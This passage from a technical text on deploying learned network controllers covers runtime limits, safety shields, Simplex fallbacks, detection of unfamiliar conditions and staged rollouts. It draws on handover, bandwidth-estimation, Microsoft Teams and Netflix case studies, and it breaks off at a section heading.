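The written result should state the limits of the search as well as its outcome. For example, it might read, "We tested version 12 in 5,000 random and 20,000 guided scenarios, with one call per link, capacity from 0.3 to 50 Mbps and loss up to 5%. The largest regret against BBR, Cubic and the incumbent was 12% of throughput, on links whose capacity halves within a second. Such links carry 0.4% of calls. We did not test competing traffic." From this, an operator can tell which calls to leave with the incumbent and what to test next.

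## Limiting what the controller can do while it runs

No search finds every failure in advance, so an operator also needs checks while the controller is running. The simplest are fixed limits on each setting. More complex checks predict the result of each proposed action, hand control to a simpler controller, or look for conditions unlike those in training. These require more knowledge of the network, and they protect users only if that knowledge is right.

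### Fixed ranges and rates of change

*38.300 v19.3.0*, from the mobile-network standards body 3GPP, already requires every automatic change to handover settings to stay within ranges that the operator's management system allows. Under 3GPP's *TS 28.313* (2024), the operator sets the lowest and highest permitted deviation from the default trigger point, each between −10 and +10 dB in steps of 0.5 dB. The operator also sets a minimum time between changes, from zero to a week, and can switch the function off.

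To choose the range, the operator must know which values are tolerable even at the worst moment. The setting will then stay in that range whatever the neural network outputs, but only if the check runs outside the neural network (Google's data-centre cooling system checks each command in two separate places) and no other program can change the setting or its limits. Such programs are easy to overlook. In 3GPP's description, for example, a separate load-balancing function can also update the ranges for handover settings.

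A fixed range does not adjust to current conditions. An offset of −4 dB, which makes phones switch early, may suit a boundary that fast trains cross but cause ping-pongs at one that people cross on foot.

Limits can also be too tight to permit any gain. If the best offset for a boundary is +5 dB and the range stops at +2 dB, better training can't help. Limits on the rate of change have the same effect on fast controllers. If a bandwidth estimate may rise by at most 1% every 60 milliseconds, it takes about 11 seconds to catch up when a link recovers from 0.5 to 3 Mbps, compared with 2.2 seconds under a 5% limit. Reductions should have a much looser limit, because a sender on a failing link needs to slow down at once. An engineer can test limits on recorded inputs by counting how often they would change the policy's action. If they would change most of its actions, the operator gains little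 from having trained the policy.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

A safety shield checks each proposed action against current conditions, and blocks or changes it if it breaks a limit. ReGuard's rules are one example. *SafeSlice* (2025) describes another, for dividing radio capacity between network slices. A model learned from data predicts the cost of the proposed action to each slice. If any cost exceeds its limit, the shield substitutes the nearest acceptable action:

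executed action = the a′ closest to a for which Ĉᵢ(s, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i

Here a is the action the policy proposes, Ĉᵢ(s, a′) is the predicted cost to slice i of taking action a′ in state s, and ωᵢ is that slice's limit. Suppose the policy proposes giving one slice 20 of 100 units of capacity, and the model predicts that 8% of the slice's packets will arrive late, when the limit is 5%. If 24 units is the smallest share that lowers the prediction to 5%, the shield allocates 24.

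The guarantee covers only the predicted cost, which may differ from the real cost for actions missing from the model's training data. One remedy is a safety margin that depends on the model's uncertainty, and Lu and colleagues report a recent O-RAN design that uses one.

Some limits, such as a total budget of radio capacity, can be enforced without prediction. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first corrects each action with fixed rules for these limits. Fixed rules cannot guarantee a slice's delay or throughput, because those depend on how radio conditions develop. For delay and throughput, the shield keeps a library of past actions whose measured violations stayed within the operator's tolerance. When it needs a replacement, it reuses the action from the most similar past situation. This avoids untried actions but assumes that similar readings lead to similar results.

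A shield also complicates further learning. If the policy proposes lowering an offset and the shield holds it, any good result that follows should be credited to holding the offset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action, and learning from the consequences of the executed one. Even then, the policy gets no evidence about the actions the shield blocked. *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* (2024) describes a similar problem with fallbacks, which interrupt learning and make the best policies harder to find.

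### Ericsson's comparison with safe baselines

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield built at Ericsson that needs no explicit limits. The paper defines safety as performing at least as well as a baseline that the operator already accepts. It uses two baselines, a rule-based algorithm in current use and a policy trained offline on past tilt changes. The learner and the baselines each propose tilting the antenna up or down or leaving it alone, and the shield picks one proposal.

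The team tried two ways of choosing which action to apply. In the "state predictor" version, a neural network predicts coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposed action, and the shield applies the action with the best predicted result. The "k-shield" applies a baseline's action with probability k and the learner's otherwise. k starts close to 1 and falls by 0.1 after every two episodes if the average reward was at least as high as in the previous two.

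All the tests ran in a simulator with 21 cells and 2,000 users. Without a shield, the learner began well below the rule-based baseline. With the state predictor, it followed the baseline closely from the start and slightly beat it early on. With the k-shield, it followed the baseline at first and overtook it later. In a test with both baselines, where the offline-trained one was worse, the state predictor chose the better proposals.

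The k-shield's protection is temporary, because its formula never raises k again. After ten successful comparisons, which can take as few as 20 episodes, the learner acts alone. Random variation would produce a success about half the time, so even a learner that never improved would have full control after about 40 episodes.

The state predictor stays in place permanently, but picking the best prediction favours overestimates, as in Q-learning. Aumayr and colleagues trained the predictor on varied data from the same simulator used for the tests, which made its task easier. They report that a version trained on a real network's history performed about as well. Capacity didn't respond to tilt in any of the experiments, so they didn't test the trade-off between capacity and coverage that makes tilt difficult to set. They acknowledge that the method also depends on having a safe baseline for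 comparison.

### Ericsson's shield built from logical rules

A baseline can itself perform badly, and a shield that copies it will do the same. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, also at Ericsson, instead define safety as keeping the network out of forbidden conditions. An engineer writes the limits in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time, such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). One of their rules is:

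φ₁ = □(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". SINR is the strength of the wanted signal relative to interference and noise. The formula requires that, at every moment, SINR is not low and both quality and coverage are high.

They translate the formula as saying that the three "are never degradated together", which is a weaker requirement. If coverage drops while the other two stay good, the network violates the formula but still does what the sentence requires. A formula for the sentence would be □¬(sinrLow ∧ ¬quaHigh ∧ ¬covHigh). Another of their rules has a similar mismatch. Its description requires that an antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches too far into other cells, but its formula requires only that there be at least one moment when the antenna doesn't overshoot. Software that enforces a formula can't detect that it differs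 from what the engineer meant.

To build the shield, the team records what happens in the simulator after each action. They keep only the measurements that the rule mentions and sort each one into bins. With ten bins each, three measurements give 1,000 combinations, whereas the 15 or more in the full state would give at least 10¹⁵. The team then uses the records to calculate the probability that each action leads from one combination to another, which gives a model of the network. The software turns the rule into an automaton, a diagram that tracks whether the network complies with the rule, and combines it with this model. Model checking finds every path in the combined model that breaks the rule. While the controller runs, the shield blocks an action if it has a 10% probability of leading to such a path.

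In the demonstration in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021), an engineer must change or relax the rule when no path satisfies it. The interface shows which actions the shield allowed and blocked in each cell, which helps the engineer notice a badly written rule.

These tests also ran only in simulation, on a network the same size as the one in the baseline study. Under φ₁, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%, so 18.4% of states still broke the rule. In another comparison, apparently for the overshooting rule, unsafe states fell from 994 to 639.

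The remaining violations could have several causes. The 10% threshold permits some risk, and if ten decisions each carry an independent 9% chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one is 61%. A lower threshold would also block more harmless actions. The model may also be wrong, since its probabilities come from limited data and it ignores most measurements. Model checking gives exact results for the model, but it can't show that the model matches the network. Nikou and colleagues left the effect of the ignored measurements to future work.

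They also report that the shield raised the total reward by 68.5%. This figure is hard to interpret because both totals are positive, but their published reward formula can never give a positive number.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A shield changes individual actions, whereas the Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when that controller's actions become dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not provide equivalent functions, so it can be much more limited. For handover, it might only return every offset to its default.

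The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable if the safe controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. Its monitor switches if the proposed action could cause an unsafe state during the next control period or leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of it. The paper proves that, with this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays safe.

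To apply this, they use a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. As long as h is positive, the safe controller can keep it positive. The monitor switches when:

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

Here x is the current state, u is the proposed action, ĥ is the predicted value of h one step later, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. If ĥ is 0.3 and λ is 0.4, the monitor switches, even though the predicted value is safe. It also switches when the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not apply.

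The proof requires an accurate model of how the system responds, a bound on how fast it can change, and a safe controller that the engineer has verified. Damare and colleagues had all three for a simulated microgrid (a small local power system), where a neural network trained by reinforcement learning regulated the voltage.

The conditions are hard to meet on a network. Suppose a video call must keep queueing delay below 200 milliseconds on a 1 Mbps link, and the sender's rate is capped at 2 Mbps. At 2 Mbps, delay grows by 60 milliseconds between decisions. After a switch, the lower rate takes another 100 milliseconds to reach the link, and delay grows by 100 milliseconds in that time. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as delay passes 40 milliseconds. If it waited until 150 milliseconds, delay could reach 310.

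Even a threshold of 40 milliseconds works only if the link stays at 1 Mbps. If capacity suddenly dropped to 0.2 Mbps, delay would grow by 900 milliseconds before the lower sending rate reached the link, and no threshold could keep it below 200 milliseconds. Capacity on mobile links does drop like this, so a fallback for a video call can reduce the harm but can't offer the kind of guarantee possible for a microgrid.

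The fallback in a network is usually the incumbent controller, which is familiar but not proven safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes an approach that requires extensive verification of the backup controller and the monitor from one that assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows, using groups of robots and F-16 aircraft as examples, that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. Such checks still have to predict what a command will do, which a network operator often can't do reliably.

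A fallback also needs to be ready in time. *xTRUCE* (2026) describes an arbiter for mobile networks in which several xApps make conflicting proposals. At each step, the arbiter starts a timer and sets aside an action from a baseline policy before examining the proposals. It replaces that action only with one it has verified, so it always has an action to apply if time runs out.

Finally, the monitor has to detect the kinds of failure that matter. The fallback in Mowgli's comparison responded only to growing delay, so it did not respond when calls sent far too little data.

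### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also switch to the fallback before any harm is visible, when there are signs that the policy may be unreliable. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three such warning signals, using Pensieve as the learned controller and a simple rule like BBA in the Puffer trial as the fallback.

- **Input novelty:** A program learned a boundary around most of the training data and flagged readings outside it. The readings were the average and spread of recent download speeds. After three flags in a row, the fallback took over.
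- **Value uncertainty:** Five neural networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, estimated how well Pensieve would do from the current state. The fallback took over when the disagreement between them fluctuated too much.
- **Action disagreement:** The team trained five copies of Pensieve from different starting weights and compared their choices of video quality in the same way.

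The team used six sets of network traces: Norwegian 3G, Belgian 4G and four synthetic ones. They trained on each set and tested on each of the others, giving 30 mismatched pairs. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three signals gave the same performance in familiar conditions.

Without a fallback, Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule in unfamiliar conditions, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst results, but with action disagreement, the average over the 30 pairs was worse than random choice. Action disagreement had a slightly better median than the other signals, so a minority of very bad failures must account for its low average. Input novelty had the best average and the best worst case, while value uncertainty had the highest single result.

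Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five copies learned different but equally good policies, whose outputs differ even on familiar links. The threshold then has to be high to avoid constant switching, which makes it miss real trouble. The value networks all evaluated the same policy, so their outputs had less reason to differ.

The input-novelty detector was also the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each copy of Pensieve. All three checks took 4 milliseconds or less per decision, which would fit within the 60 milliseconds a bandwidth estimator has for each decision.

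These were preliminary tests in emulation. On familiar links, Pensieve did worse with any of the fallbacks than without one, although it still beat the simple rule. Detection was also slow. Pensieve makes one decision for each four-second piece of video, so three flags in a row cover about 12 seconds of video.

The method also does not guarantee good performance. The engineer must have representative training data and must choose readings that reveal a change. A detector that monitors only download speeds will miss a fault that shows up only in delay. A policy can also do well in unfamiliar conditions and badly in familiar ones.

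### A fallback for bandwidth estimation

*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* applied value uncertainty to video calls. Its estimator, RBWE, learned from Microsoft's contest data and has two safeguards. Before it sends an estimate, it lowers it by an amount that grows with the spread of the policy's output. Ten Q-networks then score the resulting action, and RBWE calculates:

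uncertainty = standard deviation of the ten scores / absolute value of their average

If the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average is above 0.4, RBWE keeps the bitrate that Google's controller calculated. For example, scores that average 50 with a standard deviation of 15 give 0.3, so RBWE uses the learned estimate. With a standard deviation of 25, the result is 0.5, so RBWE keeps the bitrate from Google's controller.

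The team compared the two controllers on about 400 emulated calls. All the scores run from worse to better:

| Score | RBWE | Google's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Overall QoE, average | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| Overall QoE, worst tenth of calls (10th percentile) | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| Use of available capacity | 71.0 | 57.3 |
| Delay | 43.8 | 61.2 |

The worst calls improve considerably, but delay, which counts for only a tenth of the overall score, gets considerably worse.

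It is unclear whether the fallback contributed to any of this, because the team does not report how often it took over or how RBWE performed without it. The test calls also came from the same collection as the training data, so they probably included few of the unfamiliar conditions the fallback is meant to handle.

The threshold may be so high that the fallback rarely acts. RBWE's reward is 0.2 times the audio score plus 1.8 times the video score. If both scores average 4 out of 5, the reward is 8 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the Q-values are around 800. The ten networks' Q-values would then need a standard deviation above 320 to trigger the fallback. Unless the team rescaled the rewards, that is a very large disagreement between networks trained on the same data. Dividing by the average also makes the result depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward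 would leave the best policy unchanged, but it would raise every Q-value by 100 and make the fallback less likely to act.

### False alarms and repeated switching

Lowering the threshold makes false alarms more common. A bandwidth estimator makes 30,000 decisions in a half-hour call, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate would cause 30 needless switches to the fallback. If the fallback ran for five seconds each time, it would control 8% of the call.

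Requiring three alarms in a row before switching helps less than it would if alarms were independent. Successive observations overlap heavily, since each covers the last three seconds, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. With independent alarms, the rule would cut needless switches to about one in every 33,000 calls. But if each alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 30 alarms form about six clusters, and about four of those are long enough to cause a switch. The rule also delays every justified switch by at least 120 milliseconds.

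The operator must then decide when to return control to the learned controller. In traditional Simplex designs, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a way to switch back. Without one, at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per decision, the learned controller would run for an average of one minute before the safe controller took over for the rest of the call.

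Switching back too readily causes a different problem. Suppose the monitor uses the same delay threshold in both directions. The learned controller overfills the queue in one second, the fallback drains it in one second, and the cycle repeats 900 times in half an hour. The caller sees the picture sharpen and blur throughout. To avoid this, Damare and colleagues switch back only when:

h(x) ≥ m · η · |rate of change of h|

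Here η is the time between decisions and m is the number of steps for which the system should stay safe. With η at 60 milliseconds and m at 50, the rule looks three seconds ahead. If h is the gap between current delay and its limit, and it is changing by 20 milliseconds per second, it must be at least 60 milliseconds. (Their full rule also requires the state to be well inside its operating limits.)

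This projection uses the trend under the fallback, so it can't predict that the learned controller will fill the queue again. An operator could cap the number of switches, for example by keeping the fallback active for the rest of the call after three.

Loki combines the two controllers in one neural network, which avoids explicit switching but does not necessarily prevent the oscillation. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving the application performance of Loki via algorithm optimization* that Loki's decisions frequently jumped between the two ends of the permitted range.

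### One handover change through every layer

Consider a boundary between two cells with an offset of −1 dB. To keep the example short, assume that the policy can propose any offset, and that it proposes −4 dB. These are invented limits and readings:

| Layer | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Between −6 and +6 dB | −4 dB passes |
| Step size | At most 1 dB per change | Cut to −2 dB |
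| Interval | At least 30 minutes since the last change | 45 minutes, passes |
| Shield | Predicted problem rate of 2% or less | 1.6% at −2 dB, passes |
| Recovery | At most 40 dropped connections before the fallback can reverse the change | 600 handovers in 30 minutes, at most 5% dropped, so 30; passes |
| Unfamiliar inputs | No more than 800 handovers in the last half hour, the highest number in training | 1,500, fails |

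After the last check, the decision falls to the incumbent rule. The 1,500 handovers include a weighted total of 45 early problems and 33 late ones, an imbalance of 0.8%. This is below the rule's 1% threshold, so the offset stays at −1 dB.

The failed check also casts doubt on two of the checks that passed earlier. The shield's prediction of 1.6% came from a model whose training data included no boundary this busy. The recovery calculation was based on the usual 600 handovers, but with 1,500, a 5% failure rate would drop 75 connections. The check for unfamiliar inputs should therefore run first. The fixed limits should come last, so that they also apply to the fallback's actions.

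A single alarm is enough to switch to the incumbent rule here, unlike in a video call. With a decision every half hour and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, each cell would switch needlessly about once every three weeks and spend half an hour under the incumbent rule each time. Waiting for three alarms would leave an unreliable policy in charge for another hour.

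## Releasing control in stages

Runtime limits reduce the damage a new controller can do, but they don't show whether it is better than the current one. To find out, an operator gives the new controller authority in steps and checks the results before each increase. The thresholds in this table are only examples. In the table, a "disaster" is a call that drops or becomes unusable.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Advance when | Go back when |
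|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Missing inputs, slow computing, disagreements with the incumbent | Any effect of the controller's own actions | 99.9% of decisions arrive on time, and engineers can explain the largest disagreements | Live inputs don't match those in training |
| Advice to a person | Effects of the actions that people approve | Effects of the actions they reject | Approved changes improve results, and reviewers catch planted errors | A proposal would have caused an outage |
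| Canary release, 1% of calls | Frequent failures and large harm | Rare disasters, small gains, effects at scale | 10,000 calls pass without a disaster | The controller causes one disaster |
| Gradual expansion, 5% to 50% | Small average gains, effects on other users | Results when everyone has the controller | A test planned in advance shows a gain, and the incumbent's users do no worse | Either group's results get clearly worse |
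| Full authority | Results at full scale | How the incumbent would be doing now | | Results fall below the incumbent's last known level |

Going back is possible only if the incumbent still works and the operator has tested the switch.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new policy runs on real devices, often for the first time, while the existing controller still makes every decision. This catches ordinary software faults, such as live software that reports delay in seconds when training used milliseconds. Microsoft's engineers tried to prevent such faults in Teams by using the same scaling and preprocessing in the live software as in training. Shadow mode also shows how long each decision takes on the slowest devices, which a median time does not show.

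Shadow mode never shows the consequences of the policy's own actions. Suppose a link carries 1.2 Mbps, the incumbent sends 1 Mbps, and the new policy proposes 2 Mbps. If the new policy controlled the sender, the extra 0.8 Mbps would add 40 milliseconds of delay with each 60-millisecond decision, reaching 200 milliseconds after five decisions. In shadow mode, the sender stays at 1 Mbps and no queue forms. The policy receives readings from an uncongested link and proposes 2 Mbps again, so the log doesn't show how it would respond to the congestion it would have caused.

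We also can't tell from the log which controller is right. If the link could carry 3 Mbps, the new policy would be right to send faster, but the log might look the same.

Another difficulty arises when a policy uses its own last action as an input, as Mowgli does with the previous bitrate. The engineer can supply either the incumbent's bitrate or the policy's last proposal, but neither reproduces live operation. With the incumbent's bitrate, the policy responds to a decision it didn't make, and the policy's last proposal doesn't match the packets that arrived.

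A high rate of agreement with the incumbent controller is a poor criterion for advancing to the next stage, because a perfect copy would agree every time and improve nothing. Disagreements are more useful as a list of situations to examine in an emulator or to try first under close supervision.

### Advice to a person

In the next stage, the controller proposes actions and a person approves them. This works only for slow controllers. A network of 1,000 cells with a decision every half hour produces 48,000 proposals a day, which would take 400 hours to review at 30 seconds each. One engineer could review a day's proposals for about 20 cells in an eight-hour shift.

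Approved actions affect the live network, so the operator can begin to learn about cause and effect, but only for the actions that engineers approve. If they reject the oddest 5% of proposals, the operator gets no evidence about those actions, which are the ones that direct control would add. Reviewers may also stop paying attention after several hundred sensible proposals. The operator can check for this by occasionally planting a bad proposal, which the software blocks even if the reviewer approves it.

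*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google went through this stage with its data centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its research laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for human operators to vet and carry out. The operators learned new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. They also complained that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could get similar savings without their involvement. The later version makes a decision every five minutes, which would give a person 288 sets of recommendations to review each day.

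By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. At each step, neural networks in the cloud take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software then picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao don't call this reinforcement learning. It is planning with a learned model, much like Ericsson's controller for putting cells to sleep, but releasing control to it poses the same problem.

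Google lists eight safety mechanisms for its AI controller. Before any command takes effect, the software discards low-confidence actions, and the rest must pass checks in the cloud and in the local control system. Google also monitors the constraints continuously and keeps the cloud software in constant communication with the plant. If the AI controller breaks a constraint, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules remain on site as a backup, and a human override takes priority over any AI action.

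Google also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range later. A network operator could similarly start a new handover controller on 1% of boundaries, with offsets between −2 and +2 dB. The operator could then increase the number of boundaries and the offset range at different times, making it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

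Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, and they attribute the growth to more training data. But they compare the plants with their own past performance, which doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of weather, server load or equipment changes. Season mattered, since one operator describes the system learning to use winter conditions to produce colder water. Randomly assigning days to the AI controller or the old rules would have given a cleaner estimate.

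### The arithmetic of a canary release

A canary release gives the controller live control over a small share of calls or cells. The operator should choose these calls or cells at random from all that are eligible, because a canary made up of quiet cells and new phones will go well whatever the controller does.

A canary release that runs without a disaster puts an upper bound on the disaster rate. If a disaster has probability p in each independent call, the chance of seeing none in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 10,000 calls without a disaster, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300 disasters a day in a service with a million daily calls. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 calls without a disaster, and more if many of them come from the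 same few users.

Detecting a small improvement in a rate requires even more data. The number of calls needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To distinguish a poor-call rate of 1.8% from one of 1.6%, the operator needs 7.84 × 0.0334 / 0.000004, or about 65,500 calls per group. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple this number.

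If "poor" is a rating that callers give, only rated calls count. Suppose 1% of callers leave a rating. In a service with a million calls a day, a 1% canary would collect 100 ratings a day and need 655 days. An even split between the two controllers would collect 5,000 ratings per group each day and need 13 days. The 1% canary could still detect a doubling of the poor-call rate in about two weeks, and it would detect a rise in freezes much sooner because the software measures freezes in every call.

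Engineers will look at the results before the planned end. If they test ten times at regular intervals and stop at the first p-value below 5%, a controller with no effect will seem to have one about 19% of the time. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the controllers were equally good.) This error rate is tolerable when deciding whether to go back a stage, since a false alarm causes only some delay. When deciding whether to advance, the team should use a single test at a date fixed beforehand, or a method that corrects for repeated looks.

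### Microsoft Teams, from logs to 25 million calls

Microsoft's bandwidth estimator for Teams is the best-documented offline-trained controller released in communication networks. Khairy and colleagues trained it for about a week on their million or so call traces, using an extension of implicit Q-learning that predicts a range of returns instead of an average.

In laboratory tests of training methods, the researchers were cautious in choosing which version of a network to try. Every five passes through the data, they measured how far the network's estimates were from the incumbent's recorded ones. They then tested the three closest versions on emulated calls and took the best of them as the result. This reduces the risk of an erratic policy, but it may also discard versions that improved on the incumbent by departing further from it.

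The emulated tests covered 30 network profiles, with 15 calls on each. The estimator scored an average of 0.085 higher than the incumbent on the 1-to-5 quality scale, but the gains were uneven. Scores changed by less than 0.01 in either direction on steady links of 3 to 8 Mbps, and rose by 0.35 to 0.39 on the three lossy profiles that benefited most. Khairy and colleagues observe that no profile's average fell by more than 0.008 and describe this as "guaranteeing safe deployment", but the results fall well short of a guarantee. Even if none of the 450 calls had been a disaster, the true rate of disasters could have been 0.7%, and an average over 15 calls can hide a bad one.

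Next, the team ran the estimator in shadow mode on a small group of users and gave it control of progressively larger groups. They don't give the sizes of these groups or the criteria for moving between them. The final test lasted two weeks, assigned calls at random to the new or old estimator, and covered more than 25 million calls:

| Measure | New estimator | Incumbent | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
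| Audio score (1 to 5) | 4.4702 | 4.4701 | +0.00% | 0.0061 |
| Video score (1 to 5) | 4.1721 | 4.1700 | +0.05% | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Calls that users rated poor | 1.60% | 1.80% | −11.41% | 0.0224 |

The team had named the poor-call rate as its main measure in advance, so it could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. That rate fell by about a ninth while the quality scores barely moved, and the reason is unclear. The tiny p-values for the scores don't explain the discrepancy, because with millions of calls even a negligible difference is statistically significant.

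One explanation is that a few calls improved a lot. If video quality rose by a full point in 0.2% of calls and stayed the same in the rest, the average would rise by 0.002, which is what Microsoft measured. If callers would otherwise have rated those same calls poor, the poor-call rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which also matches Microsoft's measurements. The gains in emulation came mostly from bad links, which fits this explanation. Comparing the worst 1% of video scores in each group would test the explanation, but Khairy and colleagues report only averages.

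Another possibility is that callers noticed something the scores don't reflect. The scores are predictions from readings such as resolution, freezes, jitter and concealed audio losses. The published list of readings doesn't include the delay between one person speaking and the other hearing it, so a shorter delay might improve ratings without changing the scores.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 21% for the relative fall. The paper doesn't give the number of rated calls, but if the groups were equal in size and the ratings independent, there were about 41,000 in each group. The headline result would then be a comparison of roughly 655 poor ratings with 740. A test of that size has only about a 60% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.8% to 1.6%, and when it does detect one, it tends to overstate the effect.

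People who rate calls are also not typical of callers. Random assignment still keeps the comparison fair as long as the estimator doesn't change who leaves a rating, which it could do if callers whose calls break down hang up without rating them.

The result is still good evidence that an offline-trained controller can take over at this scale without making the average call worse. The controller probably also reduces bad calls, but the true reduction could easily be 5% rather than 11%.

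### When both groups share a congested link

Random assignment of calls has another weakness in networks, because calls compete for capacity. Consider ten calls in an office with a 10 Mbps connection. The old controller divides the capacity equally, and the new one takes twice as large a share as any old one:

| Calls with the new controller | Rate for new | Rate for old | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
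| None | | 1.00 Mbps | |
| 1 of 10 | 1.82 Mbps | 0.91 Mbps | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 1.33 Mbps | 0.67 Mbps | 100% |
| All | 1.00 Mbps | | |

An A/B test, which runs the two controllers on random groups at the same time, shows a 100% gain at any split, even though switching everyone gains nothing.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory version of this example, in which ten applications shared a link and some opened two connections instead of one. Applications with two connections got twice the throughput of those with one, regardless of how many used two. When all ten used two, throughput was the same as when all ten used one, but the share of data that had to be resent tripled.

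An operator wants to know the total effect, which is the average result if everyone has the new controller minus the average if nobody does. An A/B test measures the difference between the groups at one particular split. This difference equals the total effect only if each user's result doesn't depend on which controller the others have. Spang and colleagues use the term "spillover" for the new controller's effect on users who still have the old one.

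The bias can also make a good change look bad. Netflix had limited its video bitrates during the pandemic, and congestion had eased in several networks. Yet in an A/B test, sessions with limited bitrates had 5% lower throughput than the others. To find out why, the team ran a five-day experiment with about 14 million sessions on two 100-gigabit links to the same internet provider. The links carried similar traffic and were congested at peak hours. The team limited bitrates for 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other.

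Within each link, the limited sessions again had about 5% lower throughput. But sessions on the mostly limited link had 12% higher throughput than those on the mostly unlimited link. Congestion started later and ended earlier on the mostly limited link, which carried less traffic. This helped all its sessions, including those without the limit, which had 16% higher throughput than unlimited sessions on the other link. The A/B tests showed increases of 5% and 12% in minimum round-trip delay, but the total effect was a 24% reduction.

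Learned controllers are especially prone to this problem. If a team releases a new version every month and keeps whichever wins its A/B test, it may gradually select controllers that take capacity from other users, because one that left them more capacity would lose. Khairy and colleagues assigned estimators to individual calls, so two calls in the same office could have used different ones. Home connections probably carry few simultaneous Teams calls, which would limit the bias, but the test didn't measure harm to other traffic.

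Spang and colleagues suggest two remedies. The easier one uses the gradual expansion that operators already carry out. At each increase, the operator compares both groups with the period before the release. If the incumbent's users do worse as the new controller's share grows, the new controller is probably taking capacity from them. However, other conditions also change between the two periods. On the Netflix links, the difference between weekdays and weekends alone produced false effects in most of the measures.

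A staged release can also lead an operator to stop too early. In another of the laboratory tests, a method that spaces packets evenly had 50% lower throughput than the alternative at every split between the two. When everyone used it, throughput didn't suffer and far less data had to be resent. An operator following the usual rules would have abandoned the method at the first stage.

The other remedy is a switchback. The operator picks a part of the network that shares little capacity with the rest and, in each time interval, randomly chooses which controller gets nearly all of that part's traffic. Spang and colleagues suggest day-long intervals and giving the chosen controller 90% to 99% of the traffic, which leaves some users for measuring the spillover. When they reconstructed such an experiment from the Netflix data, its confidence intervals contained the total effect for every measure.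 A reconstructed before-and-after comparison was biased for throughput and two other measures. This evidence comes from two links at one location over five days, and they were the only links among Netflix's thousands that were suitable for checking the method.

For handover, assigning individual cells to controllers at random would put different controllers in some neighboring cells, so both would affect handovers between those cells. An operator could instead switch a whole cluster of cells between controllers, leaving out the cells at its edge, but each day would then count as only one observation. If the rate of dropped connections varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10% of its average, 14 days with each controller can reliably detect only a change of about 11% or more. Detecting a 5% change would take 63 days with each controller, or 126 days in total. Five independent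 clusters would reduce that total to about 25 days. The operator should also reset the handover offsets at each switch. Otherwise, a controller that changes an offset by 1 dB every half hour would need two hours to undo a 4 dB change made by the previous controller.

Once the new controller has full authority, operators often keep a few percent of users on the old one for comparison. On a shared link, this comparison is still biased. In the Netflix test, the throughput estimate was as wrong with 95% of sessions limited as with 5%. Keeping a whole region on the old controller, or returning all users to it on occasional random days, works better.

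### How much authority mobile operators grant

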